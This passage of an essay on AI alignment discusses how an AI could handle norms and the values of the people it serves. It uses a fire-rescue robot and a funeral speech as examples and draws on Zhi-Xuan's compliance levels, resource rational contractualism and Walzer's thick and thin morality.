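The robot cannot defer to anyone in the fire, because the man is unconscious and there is no time to find his relatives. But it only needs to know that a life matters far more than an intrusion, not exactly how much more. Suppose that entering does 1 unit of harm if the norm has no exception for this case, and staying outside does 1,000 units of harm if it has one. The robot should then enter if it thinks the probability of an exception is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If it misjudged the harm of staying outside by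 a factor of ten, the threshold would be about 1% or 0.01%, and it should still enter.

Armstrong is therefore right that the robot needs values to make the trade-off, but wrong that it needs nearly all of them. A rough idea is enough when one option is far better than the other, and when the options are closer there is often time to ask. The hardest cases are urgent ones where the options are close and the choice depends on local values. Suppose a fire breaks out in the house where the grandmother's body lies before the burial, and no living person is inside. The robot has time either to bring out the body or to stop the fire from reaching a neighbour's roof. People in one community might gladly lose a roof to save the body, while people in another, which cremates its dead, might think that choice absurd. Nearly universal values don't settle this, and a robot that had learned only the local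 burial customs would have to infer how much the body matters from how carefully people treat it.

Shah assumes that cases where the AI has no time to ask are rare. That seems plausible for a funeral planner but less so for an ambulance robot or a system that moderates millions of messages an hour. Nobody seems to have measured how often such cases also depend on values that differ between communities.

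### Roles and stored agreements

People often avoid these questions by giving someone a role. A funeral planner has a duty to consult the family before doing anything unusual, and that duty covers the computer-generated speech even though nobody foresaw such speeches when the duty arose. Zhi-Xuan favours role norms partly because learning them takes far less computation than learning everyone's preferences. A community could also settle the fire case in advance by deciding when delivery robots may force a door.

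Zhi-Xuan distinguishes three levels of compliance with norms. An AI that merely complies obeys a norm as stated. One that complies wilfully also infers what the norm leaves unsaid, such as the exception for fires. Enlightened compliance means acting on the principles behind a norm, which can involve revising it. An AI capable of this must understand what functions norms serve and how communities arrive at them. Zhi-Xuan wants such systems to propose changes and leave the decision to people.

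The commenter who brought up octopuses replied that anything short of enlightened compliance would be awful, and that an AI would need basically the same computations whether one called this learning human values or following the spirit of the law. Zhi-Xuan expects wilful compliance to be enough for quite a while, because AI systems will mostly help people in existing roles, which already have norms. That argument weakens as AI systems take on work that no human has done. But even in existing roles, the exception for fires shows how little inferring an unstated term differs from understanding a norm's purpose.

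*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide how much thought a case deserves. It starts from contractualism, the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes a lot of effort, so people use shortcuts such as rules, which store the results of past agreements and are easy to apply. For a new case, an AI can simulate the negotiation the affected people would have, or get them to hold a real one if the case is important enough.

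In one version of the proposal, the best arrangement is the one that maximizes the product of everyone's gains relative to no agreement. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are three options for the speech.

| Arrangement | Gain to grandmother's side | Gain to grandfather's side | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated speech | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Unaltered old recording | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
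| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The speech gives the larger total gain, but the old recording has the larger product because both sides get something worthwhile from it. The AI then subtracts a penalty for the effort of finding the answer. Suppose the penalty is 0 for applying a stored rule against recordings, 2 for simulating the negotiation, and 5 for asking both families. If the simulation were certain to find the best arrangement, it would be worth 12 − 2, or 10, compared with 7 for asking and 0 for the rule. If the AI knew the grandfather's relatives so poorly that half the time it chose something worthless to one side, the simulation would be worth 6 − 2, or 4, and the AI should ask the families.

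These results depend on the units, because changing the units changes a product of two gains by a different factor than it changes a cost. With units four times as large, the recording would be worth 0.75 and asking would cost 1.25, so the AI should follow the rule without asking. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to express their idea, but a developer who used it would have to solve this problem.

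In the fire, a robot could use another of their shortcuts and imagine what would happen if everyone followed a rule. If robots could enter whenever someone inside was in mortal danger, residents would lose very little privacy and some lives would be saved. If robots could enter whenever they thought it useful, people would have no privacy left. Comparing the two rules gives the robot an exception and a rough limit to it, but the robot has to know that people value both their lives and their privacy. A simulated negotiation requires more because the robot has to represent what each person wants, though Levine and colleagues allow it to fill some gaps with reasonable assumptions. The proposal therefore includes learning values in new cases, but only those of the people affected and only as far as the decision warrants.

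### Learning local moralities first

If an AI needs some knowledge of values, Michael Walzer's account of morality suggests that teaching it the shared ones first and each community's norms later is the wrong order. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalls watching television pictures of marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant and could have marched with them, but he and the marchers would probably have disagreed about how to run a health service or a school. Walzer concludes that people begin with the thick morality of their own society, rather than with a thin one common to everyone that they then elaborate in different ways. They notice what they share with others only when an event such as the march brings it out.

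*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* adopts this view and adds that people cannot easily tell which parts of their own morality other cultures share, because violations of shared and local norms feel equally wrong. Three communities may all accept a duty to save a man from a burning flat, but one may consider it a duty between neighbours, another a duty to God and the third a duty of citizens. They might therefore disagree about whether to save an enemy, a dog or the grandmother's body. An AI that had learned only the shared duty would not know how any of them would extend it to such cases.

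If Walzer is right, an AI can't learn the shared core by studying one community closely, and has to compare many. If 90% of communities hold a norm, the probability that ten randomly chosen communities all hold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a learner could easily mistake it for a universal norm. It would take 44 communities to bring that probability below 1%, and more if some of them had borrowed the norm from one another. The learner would only need to find out whether each community held the norm, without mastering its whole norm system. Even finding that out can take a lot of local knowledge, as the long fieldwork behind the search for seven cooperative principles suggests.
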